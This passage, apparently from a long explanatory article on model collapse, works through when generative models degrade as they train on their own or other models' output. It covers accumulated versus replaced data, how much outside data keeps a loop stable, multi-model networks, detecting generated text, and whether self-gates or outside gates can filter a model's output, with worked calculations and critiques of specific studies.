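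A finite sample cuts off this tail. With *T*₀ samples, a model sees few items beyond rank *r* ≈ *T*₀^(1/β). If β is 1.5 and the model learns from a million samples, the cut comes at about rank 10,000. Now suppose that a second model learns from *T* samples of the first model's output. In their simplest case, a model answers correctly on items it has seen and fails on all others. Its error on the real distribution, leaving out constant factors, is

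error ≈ *T*^(−(1 − 1/β)) + *r*^(−(β − 1))

The first term shrinks as *T* grows, but the second stays the same because generated data never contains the items beyond rank *r*. With β = 1.5 and *r* = 10,000, the error is about 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for a million generated samples and about 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 for a billion. That is a drop of less than half, whereas the same increase in real data would have cut the error to a tenth.

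Each further generation that learns from the same number of samples adds about the same amount of error, so after five generations the error can't fall below about 0.05. This growth is linear, so in the long run it is much slower than in a loop with a gain above 1.

Decoding settings can also cut or thin the tail. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 leaves out up to a tenth of the probability at each token. Lowering the temperature to 0.9 removes nothing but makes the item at rank 10,000 about a fifth as common as before, relative to the most common item. Nucleus sampling gives readers less repetitive text but reduces variety in the next model when that text becomes training data.

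Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on a model that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Large divisors are rare in random pairs (a greatest common divisor of 10 is a hundred times rarer than 1), so finding them stands in for a rare skill. A model trained on correct answers learned new divisors in sudden bursts. Models trained on another model's answers missed some of them, and more generated examples helped little.

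They found a similar flattening with Llama2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it on about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each. The model received the first 96 tokens of each passage and generated the last 32. The first generation's output was still useful as training data, though less so than real text, and the second generation's was much less useful. Llama2-7B is more than 50 times the size of OPT-125m, so the effect isn't limited to very small models. But the set-up again combined fine-tuning, real prompts and sampling that favoured probable text, with both a nucleus threshold and a temperature of 0.9.

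### How many rounds does it take?

A proof that a loop must eventually collapse doesn't necessarily show how many rounds that takes. Suresh and colleagues worked out the rate for simple models that train only on the previous model's samples. A word that occurred *m* times in the original data has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−*m*/*k*) of still being present after *k* rounds. A word that occurred 1,000 times is nearly certain to survive ten rounds and has at least a 63% chance of surviving 1,000. The time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data.

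The theory was tested on simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. The models started from wikitext2 and generated a million tokens per round, and the number of distinct tokens fell as predicted. Losing all but one token would take on the order of a million rounds, but the rarest words start to disappear in the first round.

For the bell curve, the number of rounds before collapse grows in proportion to the number of samples per round. With 100 samples per round, a typical loop's standard deviation (the square root of the variance) falls to a tenth of its original value after about 450 rounds. With a million samples, this takes over four million rounds, which is more generations of a model than any developer will train.

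Sampling error guarantees that a pure loop eventually collapses, but with large datasets, common outputs disappear very slowly. OPT-125m and the image models got noticeably worse within ten generations, so other errors probably caused much of the decline, such as imperfect training and, where the researchers used it, a preference for probable output. Suresh and colleagues' slow rates apply only when each model fits its data nearly as well as possible, and neural networks may not.

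### What later work confirmed and narrowed

Later studies have confirmed the basic result. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reproduced the decline across a range of model sizes and designs when each generation's output replaced the previous data. When the researchers kept the original data and added to it, the decline did not lead to collapse. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes slowing the decline from preventing it, and reports that no known method had fully prevented it in a closed loop without outside knowledge.

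The broader claim, that future models trained on web text will collapse, is more disputed. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), later analyses, including one by Schaeffer and colleagues in 2025, argue that the severe results depend on strong assumptions and that the effect may be weaker in realistic training. The main assumption concerns the training data. The general model of Shumailov and colleagues allows for original data, the previous generation's data and new output, but their proofs set the first two to zero. A misprint in the original article obscured this, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) fixed it in an *Author Correction*.

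Xie and Hu write that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. This is true when a model trains only on its own output, because a lost outcome can't return. But a developer can still recover by training a new model on the original data, unless that data is also lost.

Loops that involve several models are another gap in the research. Web text comes from many different systems, but in nearly all of the experiments one model learns from its own predecessor. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have examined the long-term effects of training models on each other's output. Two models might fill in some of each other's missing tails, but mixing their output would help much less if both were missing the same parts.

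Later work has also examined what happens to a model's factual knowledge. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) lightly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a model with a billion parameters, over as many as 15 generations. The previous generation produced 25%, 50% or 100% of the training text, depending on the version of the experiment. They then tested the models on 100 questions in each of five subjects, such as US history and world religions.

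One study describes three stages of decline. At first the model's answers remain accurate. Then more of them are wrong, though they are still fluent and in the right format. Finally the model stops following instructions and writes gibberish. When all the training text was generated, the variety of the model's vocabulary, measured by entropy, fell by about half, and by generation 8 it was writing about "the neighboring kingdoms of the neighboring kingdoms". When only 25% or 50% of the text was generated, the models stayed in the second stage for much longer. Asked about Spain's motives in the Americas, the 25% model gave the right answer in generation 4 with a probability of 0.945 and a wrong one in generation 6 with a probability of 0.936. A reader could not have detected the change from the model's fluency or confidence.

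That example calls for caution because generation 0 was the same unmodified model in every version, yet the paper lists a correct answer for it in two versions and a wrong answer in the third. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. In US history, with 50% generated text, accuracy over ten generations averaged 72% when they asked for a short answer but only 41% when they put worked examples before the question. Some of what looks like lost knowledge may therefore be a lost ability to handle a particular kind of prompt.

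Keisha and colleagues also tried restricting the training text to world religions and testing the model on that subject. Accuracy fell by about 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 for general text. Over 15 generations, that adds up to less than one correct answer lost per 100 questions, compared with about 13. But the restricted text was less varied from the start, with an entropy of 3.5 compared with 4.2, and the comparison covered only world religions, so it doesn't show whether the model kept its knowledge of other subjects.

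## How much outside data keeps the loop from collapsing?

The proofs that a pure loop must collapse assume that each round discards all earlier data. Most developers keep their old data and collect more, so their loops contain some outside data, meaning training data that the loop's own models did not produce. Even a little outside data can stop the error from growing without limit, but reducing the error or keeping rare cases takes more of it.

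### Three ways to treat old data

In the replacement regime, each model trains only on the previous model's output, as in the pure loop. In the accumulation regime, each model trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier model, so training takes more compute every round. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, therefore added a subset regime, where the data accumulates in the same way but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size.

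For linear regression, at least, accumulating data prevents collapse rather than just delaying it, even though the original data becomes a shrinking share of the pool. If every round adds as much data as the original dataset held, the original makes up a tenth of the pool at round 10 and a hundredth at round 100.

### Why accumulation bounds the error

Linear regression fits a line to noisy points, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses it because every step can be worked out exactly. If the true slope is *w*, the first model fits a line to outside data and gets the slope *w* + *e*₁, where *e*₁ is an error due to noise. It then generates new points from its own line, with fresh noise of the same size. A line fitted to only those points has the slope *w* + *e*₁ + *e*₂, where *e*₂ is a new error.

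With replacement, the errors simply add up:

slope after *n* rounds = *w* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ

The errors are independent and have the same expected square, *E*, so the expected squared error after *n* rounds is *n* × *E*. (With *d* inputs, *T* points per batch and noise variance σ², *E* is σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1).)

With accumulation, model *n* fits *n* batches at once, and its slope is the average of their separate slopes. The average of the first *n* − 1 is the previous model's slope. The newest batch has the previous model's slope plus *e*ₙ. Adding it therefore moves the average by only *e*ₙ/*n*:

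slope after *n* rounds = *w* + *e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/3 + … + *e*ₙ/*n*

Squaring turns these fractions into 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are.

Accumulation might help only because later models train on more data. To check this, the paper also considers replacement with a growing dataset, where round *n* uses *n* times as many points as the first, all from the latest model. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

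| Regime | Round 5 | Round 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 5 | 100 | none |
| Replacement with a growing dataset | 2.28 | 5.19 | none |
| Accumulation | 1.46 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

More data accounts for much of the improvement by round 5, but at this rate of growth the error still has no upper limit unless the old data is kept. Faster growth can also limit the error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) calculates that if the generated dataset doubles in size every round, the error in estimating a bell curve's mean stays below twice its starting value, even with no old data. This is impractical because the tenth generated dataset would have to be 1,024 times the size of the original.

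Accumulation makes each new disturbance smaller than the last, so the loop gradually stops moving. It stops wherever the errors have taken it, because accumulation doesn't correct them. The first error, *e*₁, remains at full size in every later model, as does the part of each later error that gets in. The loop gain for the slope is 1, just as it is with replacement.

*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) points out that when all the new data is generated, a learner estimating an average does better to use only the original data. The error then stays at 1 instead of rising to 1.64. Accumulation keeps this loop from collapsing, but the generated data doesn't improve the estimate.

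Accumulating data also keeps variety from disappearing. For the bell curve from the previous section, Kazdan and colleagues prove that the expected variance under accumulation settles at sin(π/√*n*)/(π/√*n*) of the original, where *n* is the number of samples per round. This is about 98% with 100 samples and 84% with only 10. When new data replaces the old instead, the variance goes to zero in both cases.

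### What happened with real models

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* tested whether language models behave the same way by training small ones from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories at a kindergarten reading level. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the outside data was itself AI-generated, but it still counts as outside data because none of the models in the loop produced it.

With replacement, the perplexity of a 9-million-parameter model on unseen stories rose from about 6 in round 1 to 11 in round 4 and 18 in round 10, while with accumulation it fell slightly, to 5.7 in round 4. When the models generated text at a temperature of 0.3, perplexity under replacement reached about 340 in round 4 and 19,000 in round 10, but under accumulation it was still below its starting value in round 4. A Llama 2 model with 126 million parameters showed the same pattern over four rounds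 at a temperature of 1.

The slight improvement under accumulation may have come from later models seeing more text and taking more training steps, rather than from anything they learned from the generated stories. But more text alone didn't prevent the decline. When the researchers replaced the old dataset each round with a larger generated one, perplexity still rose to 8.8 by round 4.

Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast in much larger models. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2, in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instruction-following. Over ten rounds, test loss rose with replacement but not with accumulation.

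They tested the subset regime in five settings, including this kind of fine-tuning and training from scratch on TinyStories. In all five, the error was higher than with accumulation and lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off. The regression argument may explain this. Each random sample adds noise, but that noise can enter the pool only through the next batch, whose share of the pool keeps shrinking. By a rough calculation, the error in estimating an average levels off at about three times the first model's error, compared with 1.64 times when every model trains on the whole pool.

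In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, however, image models trained on faces kept getting worse when generated data was added to the earlier data, though much more slowly than when it replaced that data. The paper also cites Martínez and colleagues, who saw a different kind of image model deteriorate quickly even with accumulation, but apparently only when each round added twice as much generated data as the pool already held.

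### Adding new outside data every round

Accumulation relies on a fixed stock of outside data. A steady supply of new outside data can go further and pull the loop back after it has drifted.

The bell curve gives a simple illustration. Suppose that each round discards the old data and fits the curve to *n* new samples, of which a share *a* comes from outside and the rest from the previous model. If we ignore the drift of the mean, and use the estimate that is slightly too small on average:

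new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × (*a* × original variance + (1 − *a*) × present variance)

The variance settles at (*n* − 1)*a* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*a*) of its original value, where *n* is the number of samples per round and *a* is the fraction that come from outside. With 100 samples per round, that is about 91% if 10% come from outside and about 50% if 1% do.

The loop gain in this example is (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − *a*). It is 0.89 with 10% outside data, so half of any deviation disappears in about six rounds. With 1%, the gain is 0.98 and the same recovery takes about 34 rounds. Both loops are stable, but neither settles at the original variance.

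The number of outside samples added each round, not their share, matters most here. Ten per round preserve about 91% of the variance, and one preserves about half. With 10,000 samples per round, a 1% share is 100 outside samples, which preserve 99%.

These percentages come from an illustration with one bell curve and a perfect fitting method, so they don't carry over to language models. They are somewhat too low even for the bell curve. If the mean drifts, the outside samples lie to one side of the model's own samples, which widens the mixture. Including this effect raises the two figures to about 95% and 66%.

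Kazdan and colleagues found that a language model's test loss depends on both the number and the share of outside examples in its training data. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on different mixtures of outside and generated examples. The number of outside examples explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and their share explained 34%. With 1,024 outside examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,024 generated ones improved the model. With more than 1,024 outside examples, adding generated ones nearly always made the model worse, and removing them sometimes helped more than doubling the outside data did. The study trained for only one round on each mixture, so it doesn't show what happens when errors from one round feed into the next.

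### Is there a minimum share?

Early theory suggested that the loop needs a minimum share of outside data to stay stable. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Bertrand and colleagues, who proved that retraining on a mixture of outside data and the model's own output is stable if the first model is close enough to the true distribution and the share of outside data is large enough. The result is local, so it covers only loops that start near the fixed point.

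Turgeman and Tirer reach a more encouraging conclusion for a model that fits a bell curve to accumulated data. Each round adds a batch with a share *a* of new outside samples, and the model treats all samples alike because it can't tell which came from outside. Any fixed share above zero is enough for the estimated curve to converge to the true one. The share can even fall towards zero, as long as it falls slowly. A share of 1/ln(*t*) at round *t* (about 7% at round one million) is enough, but 1/√*t* (0.1% by then) falls too fast.

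"Enough" refers to infinitely many rounds, however, and the speed depends heavily on the share. When batches are of equal size, a deviation in the mean at round *t* shrinks by a factor of about

1 − *a*/*t*

The *t* appears because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool, which weakens the outside data's pull. Over many rounds, that pull shrinks the squared error in proportion to *t*^(−2*a*). If more than half of each batch comes from outside, the pull is strong enough for the error to fall as fast as with outside data alone, apart from a constant factor. With less than half, the weak pull limits how fast the error falls. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data when 10% of each batch comes from outside, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 1% does.

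The error can also rise before it falls. In a simulation with 20 original samples and 10 more per round, it first rose by 25% when 90% of each batch was generated. When 99% was generated, it rose by 62% and was still far from zero after 100,000 rounds. Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Image quality rose above its starting level whenever some new outside data arrived. When the generated share was large, quality later stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict.

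Amin and colleagues find the same change at one half when estimating an average, but a harsher one in classification. Their example is a rule that puts numbers above some threshold in one class and numbers below it in the other. In every round, the previous model labels a share of the new examples and the rest get correct labels. Ordinary training picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on all the examples. If the model supplies more than half of the labels, training can get stuck with a wrong rule forever.

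The reason is that where the previous model is wrong, most of the new labels are wrong too, so the rule with the fewest apparent mistakes repeats the error. More data of the same kind only makes it more certain that wrong labels will outnumber right ones there. Amin and colleagues prove that other learning methods can find the right rule at any level of contamination, without knowing which labels came from the model, but they don't account for how much computing these methods need.

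*Context Collapse* (2026) reports an even more pessimistic result from Dohmatob and colleagues, whose 2025 work on "strong model collapse" shows that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving further. This is compatible with Turgeman and Tirer's result because the two concern different situations. If generated data comes from a source with a fixed flaw, collecting more of the same mixture can't remove the flaw, so the error eventually stops falling. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the model itself generates the data, and it improves as outside data accumulates. A small share of generated data can therefore limit what more data can achieve without making a loop unstable.

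### Models that train on each other's output

Developers who collect web text may train on their competitors' output as well as their own. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the theory to a network in which each model trains on its own outside data plus data generated by itself and other models. Output from another model in the network is not outside data, because an error can pass through that model and return to the model that made it.

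Two numbers describe each connection. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of model *i*'s generated training data that comes from model *j*. The amplification factor βᵢ measures how strongly a deviation in that data changes model *i*:

βᵢ = λᵢ*M*ᵢ / (αᵢ + λᵢ(αᵢ − *L*ᵢεᵢ))

Here λᵢ is the weight of generated data relative to outside data, *M*ᵢ measures how sensitive the training is to changes in the source models, and αᵢ measures how tightly the outside data constrains the parameters. The product *L*ᵢεᵢ accounts for the gap between the outside data and the source models' output. In the simplest case, with one model, no gap and *M* equal to α, the factor is λ/(1 + λ), which is the generated share of the training data. This closely matches the bell curve case, where the gain was about 1 − *a*.

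The matrix **D** has the entry βᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ for each pair of models *i* and *j*. Its spectral radius, the long-run factor by which deviations grow with each multiplication by **D**, is the network's version of the loop gain. If the spectral radius is below 1 and outside data constrains each model strongly enough (αᵢ greater than *L*ᵢεᵢ), the network returns to its fixed point after a small disturbance.

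Suppose two models get all their generated data from each other, and their amplification factors are 1.5 and 0.5. A deviation that passes through both shrinks to 0.75 of its original size. The spectral radius is the square root of this, about 0.87, so the pair is stable even though one model amplifies errors. If the second factor is 0.8 instead, the spectral radius is about 1.1 and the theorem no longer guarantees stability. The pair could still be stable, because a spectral radius below 1 is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

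The theorem also assumes that a fixed point exists, which Wei and colleagues don't prove. Near that point, one setting of the parameters must fit the outside data better than all its neighbors, which is doubtful for large neural networks. The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect training in every round, so it leaves out the sampling error that drives collapse in the bell curve.

A stable network can still lose variety between its models. Suppose every model draws equally on the output of all the models, and generated data has the same weight as outside data. Each model's average output then lies halfway between the average of its own outside data and the group's average. The differences between models halve, so their variance falls to a quarter. If generated data has three times the weight of outside data, the variance falls to a sixteenth. Groups of models that share little data with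 one another keep more of their differences.

Wei and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial dataset with eight clusters and on CIFAR-10, where they used four image models. Image quality fell as the share of generated data rose, and models that shared more data generally became more alike. But short loops between models reduced the damage on CIFAR-10 and sometimes increased it on the artificial data. Models that trained in isolation also seemed to stay diverse partly because they were getting worse in different ways. The tests were small and included no language models, and they support the general direction of the theory more than its exact threshold.

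Language models show a similar trade-off. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, found that models could learn concepts missing from their own original data by training on online text from another developer's model, which that developer's private data had influenced. The models also became more alike on the tasks they shared. One model's range can therefore widen while the range across all models narrows, so researchers measuring diversity have to specify which of the two they mean.

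### Does this threaten future models?

Researchers disagree partly because they define "model collapse" differently. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts at least four meanings in the literature: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and a build-up of artifacts from earlier models. Kazdan and colleagues use the term for a model that deteriorates until it is useless. Dohmatob and colleagues use it for a model that benefits less from additional data than it should. A loop with accumulated data could therefore avoid unlimited error growth but still count as collapsed under Dohmatob and colleagues' definition.

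Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded from one of their face experiments that keeping the original data "only delays" the decline. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* reproduces the graph and argues that the decline levels off, so keeping the original data prevents collapse as that paper defines it.

In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues question the assumptions behind the severe results and object that researchers use conflicting definitions of model collapse. The most obviously unrealistic assumption is that new data replaces the old, since existing data stays on the web after a model is trained.

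Public information about training data supports them on this point. Vu and colleagues examined the documentation for the Llama, GPT and Phi model families and found that developers reused old datasets and added new web text. They think the subset regime is closest to practice. But developers have disclosed much less since 2023, so this evidence is weaker for current models. Kazdan and colleagues consider collapse unlikely because people keep adding new material to the web and developers filter their data heavily.

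The best reply is that these arguments mostly concern average error, which can stay low while rare cases disappear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* shows such a loss in its face experiment. Under accumulation, the models still generated faces that varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories unprompted. They kept the ability to generate glasses, since they could still reproduce them when given a picture of someone wearing them.

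The subset regime is particularly risky for rare cases. Suppose a fact appears in ten documents of the original dataset and no model ever generates it. By round 10, a fixed-size sample from the pool contains one of those documents on average and has a 35% chance of containing none. By round 100, the chance of containing none is 90%. The documents are still in the pool, so a developer could give them extra weight, but would first have to notice that they matter.

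Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right that accumulation makes a general breakdown unlikely. Their case is weaker on whether it also prevents the loss of rare knowledge, because few of the experiments with language models measured that loss over many rounds.

It is hard to say how close the web is to the theoretical thresholds. Vu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, who found that AI-generated text made up as much as 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. That figure is a maximum for particular sites and is weak evidence about the web as a whole. The same share in newly collected data would be below the one-half mark at which learning slows in the bell curve model. Any such estimate also depends on detecting generated text, which is difficult.

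### Telling outside data from generated data

If developers could identify generated text, they could remove it or give it less weight. *Context Collapse* lists such filtering among the possible remedies. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that the value of filtering depends on the share of generated data. When less than half of each batch is generated, perfect detection helps by no more than a fixed factor. When 90% to 95% is generated and the pool holds a million samples, keeping only the outside samples helps about as much as having 1,000 times as many useful samples.

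An imperfect filter for generated data can still help. Suppose 90% of new data is generated and a filter catches 80% of it without removing any outside data. For every 100 documents, 18 generated and 10 outside documents remain, so the generated share falls to 64%. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, halving the error then takes about 2.6 times as much data, compared with 32 times without the filter. The filter would have to catch about 89% of the generated data to bring the generated share below one half.

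Such a filter could look for a watermark, a hidden pattern that a model's developer adds to the output, for instance by making the model slightly favor certain words. But developers may not add one, people who run an open model on their own computers can leave it out, and rewording the text can remove it. Software that tries to detect generated text without relying on a watermark covers more models but makes more mistakes, and Turgeman and Tirer regard reliable detection as an unsolved problem. A filter that wrongly removes unusual human writing could make the loss of rare cases worse.

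Provenance records show where a document came from and who or what produced it, ideally with a digital signature that makes forgery difficult. A missing record doesn't prove that a document was generated, since most human writing has none. But to anchor a loop, a developer only needs a sufficiently large and varied collection that certainly came from outside it, not a way to identify every generated document on the web. The developer can also give that collection extra weight.

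Old web archives can supply some of the outside data. A copy of the web from before ChatGPT's release in 2022 contains relatively little generated text, and its date is easy to establish. Because it contains nothing about later events, it can help preserve what earlier models learned but can't supply data about anything new.

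## Can a loop correct itself by checking its own output?

Developers who are short of outside data can try to improve the generated data by keeping the model's good outputs and discarding the bad ones. A gate is the rule or judge that decides which outputs enter the next round of training. An outside gate doesn't change when the model changes. One example is a compiler, which turns a program into instructions a computer can run and rejects faulty syntax. With a self-gate, the model in training scores its own output, so the standard can shift as the model changes.

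### What a gate does to the training data

A gate changes how common each output is in the training data:

accepted share = (model's probability × acceptance rate) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the fraction of all outputs that the gate accepts. Dividing by it makes the accepted shares add up to 1.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a gate accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it accepts 54 right and 8 wrong, so 87% of the accepted set is right. If the next model matches that set exactly, a second round raises the share of right answers to 97%. A gate that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate leaves that share at 60%, however strict the gate is.

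Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Once nearly all answers are right, each round multiplies the share of wrong ones by about 0.22. This factor is the loop gain, which would be 1 without a gate. A good gate can therefore correct a loop after a disturbance, as a steady supply of outside data does.

This calculation assumes perfect training. If the new model instead gets wrong a tenth of what the accepted set gets right, accuracy settles at 87% rather than 100%. With a weaker gate, which accepts right answers only 1.1 times as often as wrong ones, accuracy eventually falls to zero, even though every accepted set is more accurate than the output it came from.

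The calculation also assumes that every wrong answer has the same 20% chance of getting through. A gate might instead reject the same four-fifths of the wrong answers every time and accept the other fifth every time, because it can't detect that kind of mistake. After the first round, 87% of the accepted answers are right, as before. But in later rounds the gate accepts all the remaining wrong answers and still rejects a tenth of the right ones, so accuracy falls to 86% after two rounds, 72% after ten and 48% after twenty.

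Self-gates are especially likely to have such blind spots, since whatever led the model to make a mistake may also lead it to approve the mistake. Outside gates have them too. For example, a compiler accepts a program that calculates the wrong answer as long as its syntax is valid.

### When code models review their own code

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared the two kinds of gate on four models that write programs. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs from a fixed pool of prompts, a gate selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selection.

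The experiment tested five loops: one with no gate, two with outside gates and two with self-gates. Of the outside gates, the compile gate accepted any program with valid Python syntax, and the quality gate accepted programs that had at least 50 tokens and weren't too repetitive. For the self-gates, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept about a quarter. The perplexity gate kept the programs that the model considered most probable. The good/bad gate kept those for which the model's probability of "good" was highest relative to "bad".

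The table gives the share of problems that each model solved on two sets of Python exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, at the start and after five rounds.

| Test and model | Start | No gate | Compile | Quality | Perplexity | Good/bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+: SantaCoder | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| HumanEval+: StarCoder2-3B | 0.274 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
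| HumanEval+: Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.372 | 0.043 | 0.098 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
| HumanEval+: Code Llama-7B | 0.287 | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.159 |
| MBPP+: SantaCoder | 0.294 | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.069 | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| MBPP+: StarCoder2-3B | 0.492 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| MBPP+: Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.582 | 0.082 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.071 |
| MBPP+: Code Llama-7B | 0.388 | 0.214 | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.175 | 0.148 |

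Every model got worse under every regime. On HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 0.372 to 0.043 with no gate, to 0.098 with the compile gate, and to 0.122 with the good/bad self-gate.

Song and colleagues also prove that a self-gate is equivalent to no gate if it scores all of a model's likely output alike. If the gate accepts everything the model writes at the same rate, *Z* equals that rate and the two cancel, so each text's share of the accepted output is the model's own probability of writing it. They argue that self-gates tend towards this state because models give higher scores to text in their own style, and a collapsing model's style gets narrower.

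The same cancellation applies to outside gates. Once all of a model's programs have valid syntax, the compile gate has nothing left to reject. But if faulty syntax returns, the compile gate will reject it again, whereas a self-gate that has drifted may accept it.

The paper concludes that stable self-training of code models requires outside verification. Yet the good/bad self-gate ended with the highest HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. That result fits poorly with the conclusion, though it has several possible explanations.

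The outside gates were weak. After five rounds, 90% of the programs written by the compile-gated Qwen model compiled. If a tenth of its programs were correct, which is roughly its HumanEval+ score, discarding the ones that didn't compile would raise the share of correct programs only from 10% to 11%. The good/bad gate kept only a quarter of its candidates, so it could improve the selection much more.

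A program with valid syntax may still fail to run. Song and colleagues report that the compile gate raised the share of accepted Qwen programs that execute from 33% to 90%, but they apparently count a program as executing even if it stopped because it couldn't import a module. Of 500 programs they examined in more detail from the first round of a compile-gated loop, 76% stopped for that reason and only 12% ran without an error.

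Chance could also explain much of the ranking. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the scores of 0.122 and 0.098 mean that Qwen solved 20 problems with the self-gate and 16 with the compile gate. The order changed from round to round. After four rounds, the compile gate was ahead at 0.134, followed by no gate at 0.128 and the self-gate at 0.085. On MBPP+, neither self-gate finished first for any model, and StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no gate.

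According to the paper, the researchers sampled 200 attempts per problem, which should give precise scores. But every HumanEval+ score it lists corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 164, as one would expect from a single attempt at each. The comparison is also based on single training runs.

Another experiment in the paper suggests how much results can vary between runs. The researchers randomly reversed some of the compile gate's decisions. With no reversals, the model kept 23% of its starting score on the original HumanEval test. It kept 4% with 5% of decisions reversed, 18% with 10% reversed and 26% with 20% reversed. More mistakes shouldn't make a gate work better, so chance probably accounts for much of this pattern.

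Much of the damage happened in the first round, before any gate had time to drift. Qwen's HumanEval+ score fell in that round from 0.372 to 0.262 with no gate and to 0.122 with the compile gate. In theory, one round of training on a model's own unfiltered output should leave its accuracy unchanged on average, so the drop suggests a problem with the training procedure or the choice of prompts, which a gate can't repair. After one round, none of the four models did better on either test with the compile gate than without it.

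Adding outside data didn't help either. In a separate test, the researchers used a gate that checked whether programs ran, and also mixed in 5% new, verified outside data. After five rounds the model kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% with the gate alone and 36% with neither. This conflicts with the simple theory that mixing in outside data helps, but the result is hard to interpret because scores seem to vary between runs.

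The study is good evidence that filtering doesn't automatically make self-training safe, but weak evidence on whether outside gates are better than self-gates, because the outside gates it tested barely distinguished right programs from wrong ones. A gate that ran each program against tests for the problem would be a fairer example of outside verification.

Song and colleagues also prove a result more favorable to self-gates. Suppose the model's acceptance rate for every program is within *ε* of an outside reviewer's, and the reviewer accepts at least a fraction *z* of the output. Then the two accepted distributions differ by at most 2*ε*/*z*, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). With *ε* = 0.05 and *z* = 0.5, the difference is at most 0.2. If the model gets worse and the reviewer accepts only a tenth of its output, the same *ε* allows a difference of 1. A self-gate therefore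 has to become more accurate to keep the same bound as the model deteriorates, but its judgement is probably getting worse too.

### When is an imperfect gate good enough?

A gate can help only if some of the model's answers are good. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Model Collapse* with a small model that calculated the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. With greedy decoding, the model got within 1% of the correct result 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate 60.4% of the time, but the one to which the model assigned the highest probability was that accurate only 19.2% of the time.

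The model could therefore write many correct answers that it couldn't recognize as correct. The 60.4% is what a perfect gate could find, not what the model could achieve alone, because the researchers needed the correct eigenvalues to choose the best candidate.

Feng and colleagues also calculated how imperfect a gate can be. In their theory, a model assigns each example to one of two classes and gets a fraction *p* of them wrong. The gate accepts right labels at the rate *φ* and wrong labels at the rate *ψ*. With unlimited data, a new model trained on the accepted labels makes no avoidable errors if

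*p* < 1 / (1 + *ψ*/*φ*)

If *p* is above this threshold, the new model gets everything backwards.

The threshold is the error rate at which half of the accepted labels are wrong. With no gate, it is 50%. With a gate that accepts 90% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones, it is about 82%. The new model has to fit one simple rule to all of its training data, so it doesn't copy every mistake. As long as most of the accepted labels are right, that rule is the correct one.

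The outside information comes from the assumption that the gate is more likely to accept right labels than wrong ones. As Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, the theory also treats errors much like random noise. A real model's mistakes tend to follow a pattern. If a model always gets one kind of problem wrong and the gate doesn't filter out those errors, wrong labels will be in the majority for that kind of problem even if they are rare overall.

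Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 summarize news articles and found that retraining on summaries selected by an imperfect gate could produce a better model than the one that wrote them. Llama-2 was better at selecting its own summaries than Llama-3, even though Llama-3 is the stronger model. A more capable judge isn't necessarily a better gate, because a gate's usefulness depends on how well it separates one particular model's good outputs from its bad ones. But the experiment had only one round of retraining, so it didn't test whether the self-gate would drift over repeated rounds.

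### The gate decides where the loop ends up

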